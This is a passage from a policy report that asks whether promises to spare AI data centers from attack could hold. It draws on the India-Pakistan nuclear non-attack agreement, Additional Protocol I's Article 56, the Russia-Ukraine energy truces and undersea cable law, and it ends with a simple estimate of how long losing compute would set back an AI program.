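- Article I forbids any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other country, and also forbids encouraging or joining in one. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other place that holds nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material.
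- Article II requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every January 1, and whenever there is a change.
- Article III requires ratification.

The agreement has no inspections, penalties, complaints procedure or withdrawal clause. It also has no exception for military sites or for wartime.

Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026) records that the agreement entered into force in January 1991 and that India and Pakistan have exchanged lists since January 1, 1992. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row. Diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in Islamabad and New Delhi, and did so in January 2002 during a military standoff.

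Only the lists from 1999 have become public. They give coordinates only in degrees and minutes, and for some sensitive sites they give the position of a nearby town. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometers. The larger circle would cover 113 square kilometers, so a pilot could use the list to avoid the area but not to bomb the site accurately.

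### Disputes over what the lists leave out

A week after the first exchange of lists, a press report quoted unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites, but neither government confirmed this. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently consider the lists incomplete, and some think each country has left off an enrichment plant. In 2017 Pakistani officials accused India of building a secret nuclear site at Challakere, though India would not have to list the site until it held nuclear material. Dalton is almost certain that neither country lists the depots where it keeps its warheads.

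Mehmood argues that leaving a site off the list doesn't break the agreement, because each government prepares its own list. That is a generous reading of Article II, which refers to each country's nuclear sites without exception. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also describes the lists as covering the sites that fall within the agreement's definition. But neither government has publicly accused the other of breaching Article II, so in practice both seem to accept gaps in the lists.

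Article I protects "any" nuclear installation, listed or not, so the omissions matter less than they might. An attacker could still claim not to have known that an unlisted building was a nuclear installation. According to Mehmood, the two governments have never settled the status of unlisted sites.

### The record in crises and in May 2025

The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan has stayed in force through several crises and the 1999 Kargil war. Mehmood finds no verified case of either country attacking a nuclear site or planning to. The agreement has not removed the fear of an attack, though. In the early hours of May 28, 1998, shortly before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned India's high commissioner and warned against a strike that it believed India and Israel were preparing. India replied that it would honor its obligations, citing the agreement. The United States concluded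 that an attack was unlikely.

The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities faced its hardest test in 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had governed how the two countries shared their rivers since 1960. In May they fought for four days with drones and air strikes. *What can we learn from South Asia's most under-appreciated nuclear safeguard*, published soon after the ceasefire by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, reported that no nuclear facility had been harmed and credited the agreement.

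The restraint was narrow. India struck air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute findings reported in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*. A base that launches nuclear weapons does not necessarily count as a nuclear installation under the agreement unless it stores the warheads.

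Kirana Hills, near the Pakistani air base at Sargodha, has long been reported to have links to Pakistan's nuclear program, and whether an Indian weapon hit it remains disputed. In Northeast Herald's *We have not hit Kirana Hills*, an Indian air marshal denied a strike there. But in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's top military officer during the fighting, said that a Harop, a drone that circles until it finds a radar to destroy, had found no target, run low on fuel and come down on the hills, according to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). Pakistan's Foreign Office rejected this too, saying that no strategic asset had been compromised, as The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026) reports.

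If Chauhan is right, India probably did not break the agreement, because Article I forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. Nobody has said publicly whether Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's list. The incident is still a warning, because a country under attack can't see what a drone's operator intended. The former Indian diplomat KP Fabian says in IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) that Pakistan might have taken the drone for a deliberate attack on its nuclear weapons. The contact clause that Pakistan gave up in 1988 might have provided a routine way to ask India about the drone.

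### Did the agreement restrain anyone?

Analysts who credit the agreement give several reasons it has survived. Both countries have sites the other could hit, and bombing a reactor could spread fallout across the border. The terms are simple, and without inspections there is little to quarrel over. NTI adds that the two governments keep the agreement apart from the rest of their relationship, so it can survive when they are barely speaking. Mehmood emphasizes that it leaves both nuclear weapons programs alone, so neither country has to weaken its deterrent.

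Dalton is more skeptical and calls the agreement "merely symbolic". On this view, the two countries spare each other's nuclear sites because they fear retaliation, and would do so without the agreement. History gives this view some support. India did not bomb Kahuta in the early 1980s, before the agreement existed, and South Asian Voices attributes that restraint to international pressure. Dalton also expects both countries to attack nuclear weapons sites in an escalating war, whether or not the agreement covers them.

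The May 2025 conflict doesn't show which of these explanations is right. India was willing to suspend an old treaty to punish Pakistan, but it had little to gain and much to lose by bombing a reactor. The agreement probably does more to prevent false alarms than to stop a government that has decided to attack. It allowed India to repeat a specific promise in 1998, and every January it allows both governments to show that they still stand by that promise. Similar reassurance would be useful to two countries worried about sabotage of their AI projects, though it would be much less than a guarantee.

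An extension that India proposed and Pakistan refused is better evidence of what a country gives up by making such a promise. In January 1994 and again in October 1998, India suggested that the two countries also promise to spare cities and economic targets. This is the closest precedent for a promise about data centers, which are economic targets too. Pakistan's army is weaker than India's, so Pakistan relies on being able to threaten India's cities and economic targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it replied that India should first pull back troops, long-range artillery and strike aircraft, and India did not agree. The two countries had promised to spare nuclear sites, which neither had much reason to hit, but they did not extend the promise to targets that Pakistan needed to threaten. A country that relied on sabotage to keep up in AI would be in a similar position to Pakistan.

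### What Article 56 protects

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, even if they are military objectives, when the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. The same rule covers other military objectives at or near these sites. It does not cover enrichment plants, research reactors or fuel stores.

A nuclear power station loses its protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. For a dam or dike, the enemy must also be using it for something other than its normal function. Even after a site loses its protection, an attacker must take all practical precautions against releasing radiation or floodwater. The article also forbids reprisals against protected sites and requires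 states to try to avoid placing military objectives near them, although they may install defenses.

States can mark these sites with a special sign, three bright orange circles in a row. A site without the sign keeps its protection.

Under paragraph 6, states should make further agreements to protect such sites. Akhtar and Neog point out that India and Pakistan made one about a decade later, and that it covers more kinds of nuclear site than Article 56 and has no conditions. Neither country has joined the protocol, so Article 56 doesn't bind them. It doesn't bind the United States, Israel or Iran either.

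### Attacks since 2022

| Date | Site | Attacker | Kind of site | Has the attacker joined the protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine | Russia | Power station | Yes |
| June 2025 | Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, Iran | Israel and the United States | Enrichment and research | No |
| March 2026 | Natanz, Iran | Israel and the United States | Enrichment | No |
| March 2026 | Near Dimona, Israel | Iran | Nuclear research center | No |

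Article 56 fully applied only at Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power station, and it failed to protect the plant. Russian troops fired on the plant and captured it, the first time an army had taken over a working nuclear plant during a war between states. Russia would struggle to use the article's exception, because it would have to show that the plant's electricity directly supported Ukrainian military operations and that an attack was the only way to cut it off, but Russia wanted to hold the plant. Mehmood thinks Moscow deliberately raised the danger of a release to put pressure on Ukraine's neighbors. That is hard to prove, and a desire to control a major power source would also explain the seizure. The troops did not destroy the reactors, which would have endangered their own side.

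The attacks on Iran broke a broader norm rather than Article 56. Supporters described them as preventive self-defense or as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Iran answered the strike on Natanz in March 2026 by firing at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona, but hit a spot eight miles away. South Asian Voices reports that neither attack caused casualties or released radiation. It also lists Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, among the places Israel and the United States targeted. NDTV's *Explained* mentions only concerns about Bushehr and the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, so the evidence that a running power reactor was attacked is weaker than the evidence for the strike on Natanz.

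The norm that South Asian Voices says these attacks eroded was already weak in the Middle East. Iran attacked Osirak in 1980 and Israel did in 1981, American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the first Gulf War, and Israel bombed a Syrian site in 2007. In most of these cases the attacker wanted to stop a weapons program and the target had no nuclear weapons. But Soviet leaders decided against striking China in the late 1960s, and American leaders decided against striking the Soviet Union and China, and later North Korea in the 1990s. Mehmood says they expected such strikes to do little against the programs and to risk a wider war. They held back without any agreement, which fits Dalton's explanation better than NTI's.

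### How the atomic energy agency responded

Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passed resolutions against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities in 1983, 1984, 1985 and 2009. A 1987 resolution described an international agreement as urgent, but negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva never finished one. The Treaty of Pelindaba, adopted in 1996, unconditionally bans armed attacks on nuclear installations in Africa, but the continent has so few reactors that the ban has hardly been tested.

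Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked, regardless of the context or circumstances". The agency cannot punish an attacker, and Israel and the United States struck Natanz again nine months after the first strikes. It can keep staff on site, as it does at Zaporizhzhia, to warn of danger and report independently of both armies. No comparable body exists for data centers.

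The attacks also made it harder for the agency to see what Iran was doing, because Iran restricted access to its nuclear facilities after the strikes of 2025. A government that bombed a rival's AI site to enforce an inspection agreement might lose inspection access in the same way.

Grossi values the agreement between India and Pakistan but warns that other regions can't simply copy it, because each has its own dynamics and technology. The same caution applies even more strongly to data centers, which are a different kind of site.

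### How far the comparison goes

The most obvious difference between nuclear sites and data centers is that fallout from a bombed reactor can reach the attacker's own people. This gives an attacker a selfish reason to hold back that doesn't apply to a data center.

Radiation explains less of the restraint between India and Pakistan than it seems to. Fear of a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta led to their agreement, and such a strike would release much less radiation than one on a working reactor. Pakistan was afraid of losing its weapons program, and India was afraid of what Pakistan would do in return. Two governments that each feared the other would strike its frontier AI data centers would be in a similar position if both could retaliate.

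The military disadvantage of sparing a site varies more among data centers than among nuclear sites. An enrichment plant contributes nothing to current fighting, so an army loses little by sparing it, and the same is true of a campus that only trains models. A cloud data center that runs targeting software does contribute, so an enemy that promised to spare it would give up a military advantage. The nuclear precedent therefore supports promises to spare training sites better than promises to spare commercial clouds.

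The agreement between India and Pakistan protects military and civilian nuclear sites alike, so neither side has to determine what a site is used for. Under Article 56, protection depends on use, so an attacker can argue that a site doesn't qualify. A pledge on data centers that excluded military computing would need inspections, and India was wary of even a contact clause that might lead to them.

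A list of AI sites would also be harder to keep current than a list of nuclear sites. In 2024 India had 22 power reactors and Pakistan had six, and reactors take years to build and can't be moved. AI sites grow much faster, and Yandex moved its supercomputers within weeks of an attack. A list exchanged once a year would soon be out of date, although Article II of the India-Pakistan agreement already requires updates whenever something changes.

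Dalton proposed adding large dams to the agreement, but India has 5,102 of them and Pakistan has 163. To avoid long, unequal lists, he suggested that each country list the same number, perhaps the 50 or 75 whose failure would do the most damage. The United States and China could likewise protect an equal number of data centers. This would leave many more American sites than Chinese ones uncovered, but it would protect the few that are hardest to replace.

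Sabotage is the part of the comparison with the least evidence. Article I forbids "any action" aimed at causing damage, which seems broad enough to include hacking, but the text never mentions it, so Mehmood wants a separate ban on cyberattacks. India and Pakistan both used cyber operations during the fighting in May 2025, and nobody has reported one against a nuclear site. But a hidden attack might never become public, so the two countries' record is much better evidence about bombing than about the covert sabotage on which MAIM relies.

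## Have promises to spare power grids and cables held?

Power grids and undersea cables resemble data centers more closely than reactors do. The same substation can feed a hospital and an arms factory, and the same cable can carry bank transfers and military orders, so an army that spares them gives up a military advantage. Data centers also depend on both, so a state could keep its promise to spare a data center and still shut it down by cutting its power or network connection.

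Since March 2025, Russia or the United States has announced four pauses in strikes on energy sites in the war in Ukraine. The only pause with a published list of protected sites reduced attacks for about a month, and the latest failed within hours. The main cable treaty exempts countries at war, so navies have cut enemy cables without breaking it.

### What Russia and Ukraine each stand to lose

Russia began firing missiles at power plants and substations across Ukraine on October 10, 2022, and has started a new campaign every autumn since, according to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), a history on the blog The Long War. UN monitors found that attacks in 2024 destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter. Ukraine has answered mainly with drone strikes on Russian oil refineries, which make fuel for the army and products for export.

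Strikes on energy sites deprive Ukrainians of light and heat, and Russia of fuel and income. A truce on "energy" could therefore protect one country much more than the other, depending on which sites it covered.

### The limited truce of March 2025

The energy truce began as a substitute for a full ceasefire. Ukraine agreed on March 11, 2025 to stop all fighting for 30 days, but Russia refused unless the deal also limited Ukraine's military, for example by ending foreign military aid, according to The Kyiv Independent (*Ukraine informs US about Russia's energy ceasefire violations, Ukrainian official says*). On March 18, after a call between Trump and Putin, Russia announced a 30-day halt to strikes on energy infrastructure. Both sides attacked energy sites that night, according to the market data company S&P Global (2025).

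A week later the Kremlin published a list that it said Russian and American negotiators had agreed. Meduza's *Kremlin publishes list of energy infrastructure covered under partial ceasefire* (2025) reproduces it:

- oil refineries
- oil and gas pipelines and storage sites
- power plants, substations and other equipment that generates or transmits electricity
- nuclear power plants
- hydroelectric dams

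The two sides could extend the truce, and if either broke it, the other could consider itself released. The list named types of site but not individual sites. Pavlo Palisa, a deputy head of Ukraine's presidential office, said Ukraine never gives anyone the coordinates or a complete list of its critical facilities. Keeping them secret was sensible, since Russia was already looking for them, but it meant the two sides could disagree about whether a particular building was covered.

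Russia and Ukraine didn't agree on when the truce began. Russia counted from March 18 and Ukraine from March 25, so a Ukrainian drone strike on an oil facility in the Krasnodar region on the night of March 18 was a violation by Russia's count but not by Ukraine's.

Nobody monitored the 2025 energy ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine sent the United States evidence of Russian strikes, and on April 16 its foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, asked for the ceasefire to be monitored, according to The Kyiv Independent's *There was no ceasefire* (2025). Tykhyi had counted more than 30 Russian attacks on energy sites since March 25, according to Protz's *Russia has violated energy ceasefire over 30 times since 25 March* (2025). The Kremlin accused Ukraine of attacking every day.

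The truce seems to have changed what both governments did, though both had reason to exaggerate. The Kyiv Independent found that Ukraine had stopped its drone strikes on refineries and fuel depots. LB.ua's *What was agreed in Riyadh* (2025) reports that, by Zelensky's account, Russia reduced its attacks on energy sites. Zelensky had little motive to credit Russia with restraint, so his statement is fairly good evidence.

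Zelensky said that during the truce Russia hit other civilian infrastructure harder and the total number of drones and missiles did not fall. On April 18 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the month was over and that Putin had given no new instructions, according to The Moscow Times' *Pause in Air Strikes on Ukraine's Energy Grid* (2025).

### The pause of January 2026

Trump asked Putin for another pause during a severe cold spell in January 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Putin agreed to not fire on Kyiv for a week* (2026) describes a halt to air strikes on the capital until February 1 and says Ukraine was ready to match it. The Associated Press's *Trump says Putin agreed to temporary halt in energy attacks on Ukraine* (2026) describes a halt in energy attacks and says the terms were unclear. A power station outside Kyiv would be protected only under the second description.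 Zelensky said there was no formal truce and that Russia had turned to bombing roads and railways.

### Trump's announcement of September 14, 2026

By September 2026, American diesel prices were high and congressional elections were two months away. Trump blamed Ukraine's refinery strikes for the diesel shortage and urged Ukraine to stop them. On September 10 Peskov had said there were no substantive talks about an energy truce, according to Sputnik's *No Substantive Talks About Possibility of Energy Truce With Ukraine Right Now* (2026). Four days later Trump wrote on social media that both countries had agreed not to hit each other's energy targets.

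Trump gave no details, and neither government published a text. Zelensky treated the announcement as an American proposal. Meduza's *Trump claims Moscow and Kyiv agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026) quotes him saying that Ukraine would stop if Russia really stopped attacking the power system, other critical infrastructure and food supply routes. Zelensky also wanted an agreement that would outlast Russia's parliamentary elections that month, because he suspected Moscow wanted only relief from fuel shortages until the vote.

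Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce 'a very good idea'* (2026) reports that Peskov praised the truce in those words the next day, but discussed it mostly in terms of refineries and fuel exports. The night before, Ukrainian drones had hit the Syzran refinery and a Russian strike on Kyiv had damaged two gas stations. The New Voice of Ukraine's *'Peace, not a ceasefire'* (2026) reports that Peskov said on September 24 that Moscow was not seeking a "temporary settlement".

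### The "energy ceasefire" of October 11, 2026

On October 11 Trump posted that an energy ceasefire was taking effect immediately. *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (Blann, Morton and Binkley, 2026) reports that Russia attacked a power plant in Kharkiv that evening, after the post. Overnight Russia also hit gas production sites belonging to Naftogaz, Ukraine's state oil and gas company. Ukrainian drones appeared to spare Russian refineries that night, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire* (2026).

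Zelensky said he had learned of the agreement from the media, and the Kremlin never formally confirmed it. *Контакты продолжаются* (Latukhina, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that Peskov would not say whether the agreement covered only refineries, and that American media thought Trump had meant only those. A truce limited to refineries would have protected Russia's weak point and left Ukraine's grid open to attack as winter approached.

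Russia did not admit to breaking the ceasefire. *Russia Declines To Comment on Trump's Claimed Energy Ceasefire* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the Defense Ministry's report for that day listed transport, drone factories and troops as targets but no energy sites. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that the Kremlin had refused the truce to keep up pressure on Ukraine before winter, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026).

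On October 13, Russia carried out one of its largest attacks on the grid. Zelensky said it had badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. The next day Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, accused Ukraine of attacking refineries in the Saratov and Ryazan regions, according to Sputnik's *Ukraine Attacks Two Oil Refineries, Shows No Move Toward Energy Ceasefire* (2026). If Novak was right, Ukraine had held back for less than three days.

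| Pause | Published text | Monitor | How long it held | What each side alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 to April 18, 2025 | Kremlin list of site types | None | Partly, for about a month | Ukraine counted over 30 strikes; Russia alleged daily attacks |
| Late January to February 1, 2026 | None | None | Unclear | Ukraine said Russia had switched to roads and railways |
| September 14, 2026 | None | None | Less than a day | Each side reported new strikes |
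| October 11, 2026 | None | None | Hours on the Russian side, at most three days on the Ukrainian | Ukraine reported a power plant hit; Russia reported two refineries hit |

None of the pauses is known to have covered data centers. On the day Trump announced the October ceasefire, Ukrainian drones shut down the Yandex site in Vladimir.

### What has happened since

On October 20 Zelensky offered to spare selected Russian energy sites if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's, and said Putin had rejected the offer (EconoTimes, *Witkoff Meets Putin on Oslo Talks; Russia Keeps Energy Truce Stance*, 2026). The next day Peskov repeated that Russia needed peace, not a truce (Kommersant, *Песков: России нужен мир, а не перемирие*, 2026). American envoys kept talking to both sides, and in November they warned that this round of talks might be the last realistic chance of a deal before Democrats took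 control of Congress (Zadorozhnyy, *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out*, 2026).

The attacks became more frequent. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with government backing, reported 76 attacks on energy sites in one week in October (*Russia's Answer to Trump's Energy Ceasefire?*). Ukraine's energy ministry counted 150 in the week before December 7 (Rannou, 2026, *Russia launched 150 attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure last week*). Tykhyi's figure works out at about ten a week during the 2025 truce. Ukrainian officials may not have counted attacks the same way each time, but a gap this large suggests that even a badly kept written truce was worth having.

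Russia's grid may also be under growing strain. *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Russia's energy minister listed mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment among winter preparations. A draft decree from the ministry mentions damage from sabotage. If people in both countries faced a cold winter, Russia would have more reason to accept a truce that covered power plants as well as refineries.

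### Prosecutions over strikes on the grid

The International Criminal Court has issued four arrest warrants over Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 10, 2022 and March 9, 2023. The first two, in March 2024, were for Sergei Kobylash, the commander of Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June 2024 the court issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defense minister at the time of the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. The charges include attacking civilian objects, causing excessive harm to civilians, and inhumane acts as a crime against humanity.

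The warrants did not stop the campaign. According to UN monitors cited in Global Rift, nine waves of attacks followed between March 22 and August 31, 2024, the first less than three weeks after the court issued warrants for Kobylash and Sokolov. Russia doesn't recognize the court or hand over its officials. Its refusal to hand them over had also obstructed American prosecutors, who in 2020 charged six Russian military intelligence officers with cyberattacks that included the first known blackouts caused by hackers. One of these blackouts cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015.

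The warrants may still matter, because they restrict where the four men can travel and could outlast the war. They would be a weaker precedent for data centers, because cloud outages usually harm civilians less than winter blackouts do.

### The law on undersea cables

Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of the data that crosses oceans. States signed the first treaty to protect them, the Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, in Paris in 1884, and it is still in force. Its members must punish anyone who breaks a cable on the high seas deliberately or through culpable negligence. A warship may also require a suspect vessel to show its papers. The US Navy used this power in 1959, when it boarded a Soviet trawler after several transatlantic cables broke off Newfoundland.

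Under Article XV, however, the convention does not "restrict the freedom of action of belligerents". Its drafters were protecting commerce in peacetime and left navies free to cut an enemy's cables.

Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which govern war on land, bars an army that occupies territory from seizing or destroying cables linking that territory to a neutral country except in "absolute necessity". The army must restore the cables and settle compensation when peace is made. The article doesn't cover cables between two enemies, or cables between a neutral country and unoccupied territory. In 1898 the US Navy cut a British company's cable between Hong Kong and Spanish-held Manila. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing.

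The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) repeats the duty to punish cable breaking, but has gaps even in peacetime. Each state has to punish only people under its jurisdiction and ships that fly its flag, and many states have never passed the necessary laws. Beyond 12 nautical miles from shore, a country whose cable breaks generally can't board a foreign ship just because it suspects sabotage. A saboteur can therefore choose a ship registered in a country with little interest in prosecuting.

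### From 1914 to the Baltic and Taiwan

On August 5, 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's main cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send messages by radio or over lines that neutral countries controlled, and British codebreakers could read many of them. In 1917 they deciphered a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. German cruisers raided British cable stations in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, but Britain had far more cables and could reroute its traffic.

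Britain cut enemy cables again in the Second World War. In July 1945 its midget submarines cut Japanese lines off Saigon and Hong Kong, partly to force Japan to use radio. During the Cold War the US Navy secretly tapped Soviet military cables in the Sea of Okhotsk, so it had a reason to keep them intact. States have generally spared cables when they gained more from leaving them alone than from cutting them.

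The recent incidents took place in peacetime, and in most of them investigators could not prove intent. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group, counts roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide and attributes most to fishing and anchors, so a saboteur can plausibly claim that the damage was an accident.

- In February 2023 two Chinese vessels were suspected of cutting the two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, which then had slow internet for weeks. Taiwan did not establish that the cuts were deliberate.
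- In November 2024 two Baltic cables broke as the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3 passed. It anchored off Denmark for a month, but Swedish investigators could not determine whether it had acted deliberately.
- On December 25, 2024, the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor across a power cable and four data cables between Finland and its neighbors. Finland seized the ship and prosecuted three officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction, because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters.
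- In February 2025 the Hong Tai 58, a ship registered in Togo with a Chinese crew, damaged a cable between Taiwan and the Penghu islands. The damage was inside Taiwan's territorial waters, and a court there sentenced the captain to three years in prison.

The cases in Finland and Taiwan ended differently largely because of where the damage occurred. Data centers are on land, so a government can arrest and try a saboteur it catches there. A hacker working from abroad would be harder to prosecute, more like the crew of the Eagle S.

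### When do such promises hold?

The table scores each promise on four conditions that seem to help promises hold, with 2 for met, 1 for partly met, and 0 for absent. Equal exposure means that each side could suffer similar harm if the other retaliated. A low gain from attacking means that a government gives up little military advantage or bargaining power by holding back. The scores are judgments. The table includes India and Pakistan's agreement on nuclear sites for comparison.

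| Promise | Equal exposure | Clear list | Monitor | Low gain from attacking | Total | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local truces for repairs at Zaporizhzhia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes, for short periods |
| India and Pakistan, nuclear sites | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Cables in peacetime | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Disputed, because intent is hard to prove |
| Energy truce, March 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Partly |
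| Energy ceasefire, October 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The truces at Zaporizhzhia are the best contrast with the failed ones, because the same two armies made them during the same war. *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that one was in effect on December 5, after strikes had cut the plant's external power line and left the plant dependent on diesel generators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has staff at the plant and has arranged such truces since 2025, announced the truce. Everyone knew which place it covered and what the repair crews had to do, and a nuclear accident would have hurt both countries. Such conditions are rare, so the high score is weak evidence about truces that cover a whole country.

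The gain from attacking also changes with the season. The March 2025 truce began as the cold weather was ending, when blackouts do less harm. The October 2026 ceasefire would have required Russia to stop attacking just before winter. The timing probably explains more of the difference than the missing list does, though there are too few cases to separate the two.

Promises may hold only where nobody much wants to attack anyway. The 2025 truce is some evidence against this, because Ukraine stopped hitting refineries that it clearly wanted to hit and Russia hit fewer power plants. But Ukraine also needed American weapons and didn't want to be blamed for breaking Trump's truce. No stronger country could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

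### How a data center pledge would score

| Pledge | Equal exposure | Clear list | Monitor | Low gain from attacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, bombing of listed training sites | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| United States and China, covert sabotage of the same sites | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Russia and Ukraine, pause on data center strikes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The United States has far more computing power to lose than China, but China would have more trouble replacing its chips. Russia and Ukraine have both lost data centers this year, though Ukraine now has less to protect because some of its companies have since moved their data abroad.

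A pledge between the United States and China could work better than the energy truces, because large AI sites are few and visible from space. Ukraine would probably refuse to give Russia a list of coordinates. Ukraine and Russia could instead name companies or types of site, but they would then have to agree on whether a telephone exchange counts as a data center.

A missile strike on a data center in Indiana would be obvious without a monitor, although a neutral one could help if a government claimed that the site had been doing military work. After hidden sabotage, as after a cable break in the Baltic, the victim may never learn whether the damage was an accident. In Russia and Ukraine, customers and network monitors notice outages quickly, but no neutral body decides who caused them.

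An army could spare a data center campus that only trains models without giving up much. It could have more to gain from attacking if its government came to believe that a rival was close to superintelligence, just as Russia had more to gain from hitting Ukraine's grid as winter approached. Russia and Ukraine would give up less by sparing data centers than by sparing power plants and refineries, so a pause on attacking data centers might hold somewhat better than the 2025 energy truce did.

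A pledge with an exemption like the cable treaty's Article XV would lapse when its parties went to war. The illustrative pledge between the United States and China would still apply in war, and neither side could withdraw until the war ended.

Russia turned to other civilian targets during the 2025 truce, and an attacker bound by a data center pledge could do the same. The illustrative pledge covers a site's dedicated power and cooling, but not the public grid or the cables that connect the site to its users. Adding the grid and cables would expand the pledge from a short list of campuses to something close to a ban on attacking infrastructure. Russia and Ukraine have not managed to sustain such a ban for energy alone.

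## How much would an attack delay an AI program?

The longer an attack on a training campus would delay an enemy's AI program, the more an army gives up by sparing it. Analysts who want to keep data centers under threat of attack assume a delay long enough to frighten a rival or change the outcome of a race. Supporters of a pledge to spare them assume a delay short enough that a government would lose little by giving up the option. Hardening a data center is worth the money only if the damage from an attack would cost more than the protection. Few people have tried to estimate the delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among its open questions how long a country would need to build an AI data center or reach a given level of capability.

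### What an attack destroys and what survives

A missile that hits a frontier site destroys chips, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. The owner also loses any training done since the last saved copy of the model and the time it takes to replace what was destroyed. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

A company whose data center is attacked would still have its other sites and its researchers, who seldom work where the chips are and whose methods may be worth more than the building. It would also keep its model weights if it had copied them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three every year. On that trend, a company that lost two thirds of its chips could train an equally capable model a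 year later on the remaining third.

But better methods come partly from experiments, which need chips. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, inference and training runs used less than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and much of the rest went to research. So an attack on the chips would slow the search for better methods too.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a country loses a share *s* of its compute, and its compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year. It then has 1 − *s* of its old stock and must grow back to where it was:

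setback in years = −ln(1 − *s*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year, losing 30 percent of it delays the program by about four months, and losing 90 percent delays it by about two years.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that compute capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows how many months a country would need to regain the amount of compute it had on the day of the attack.

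| Share lost | Stock grows 3-fold a year | Stock grows 2.6-fold | Stock grows 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold, and all planned deliveries still arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 4.5 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 8.7 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 25 | 29 | 68 | 8.1 |

Every column but the last uses the formula, which assumes that building continues at the same percentage pace, so a country with half as many chips would add half as many new ones. That might happen if the income from running chips pays for the next ones. The last column assumes instead that the chip factories are not attacked and deliver as many chips as they would have anyway. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a year's deliveries are larger than the whole existing stock, so replacing even a 90 percent loss takes only eight months.

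For a rich country with intact suppliers, the outcome would probably fall between these two cases. Chips would keep arriving, but some would have no data center to go into. In a long war, the enemy would also attack the new sites, and growth could fall well below any of these rates.

An attacker could directly target the growth of a rival's computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with chip factories as a possible form of covert sabotage. If sabotage cut annual growth from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold for one year, the rival would end that year with 42 percent less compute than planned, even without losing a data center. Spoiling a training run would instead set the rival back by the length of the run plus the time engineers need to find the fault. But a company that tests its unfinished model every week and keeps old copies would lose far less time than one that discovers the problem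 at the end.

### How much one site is worth

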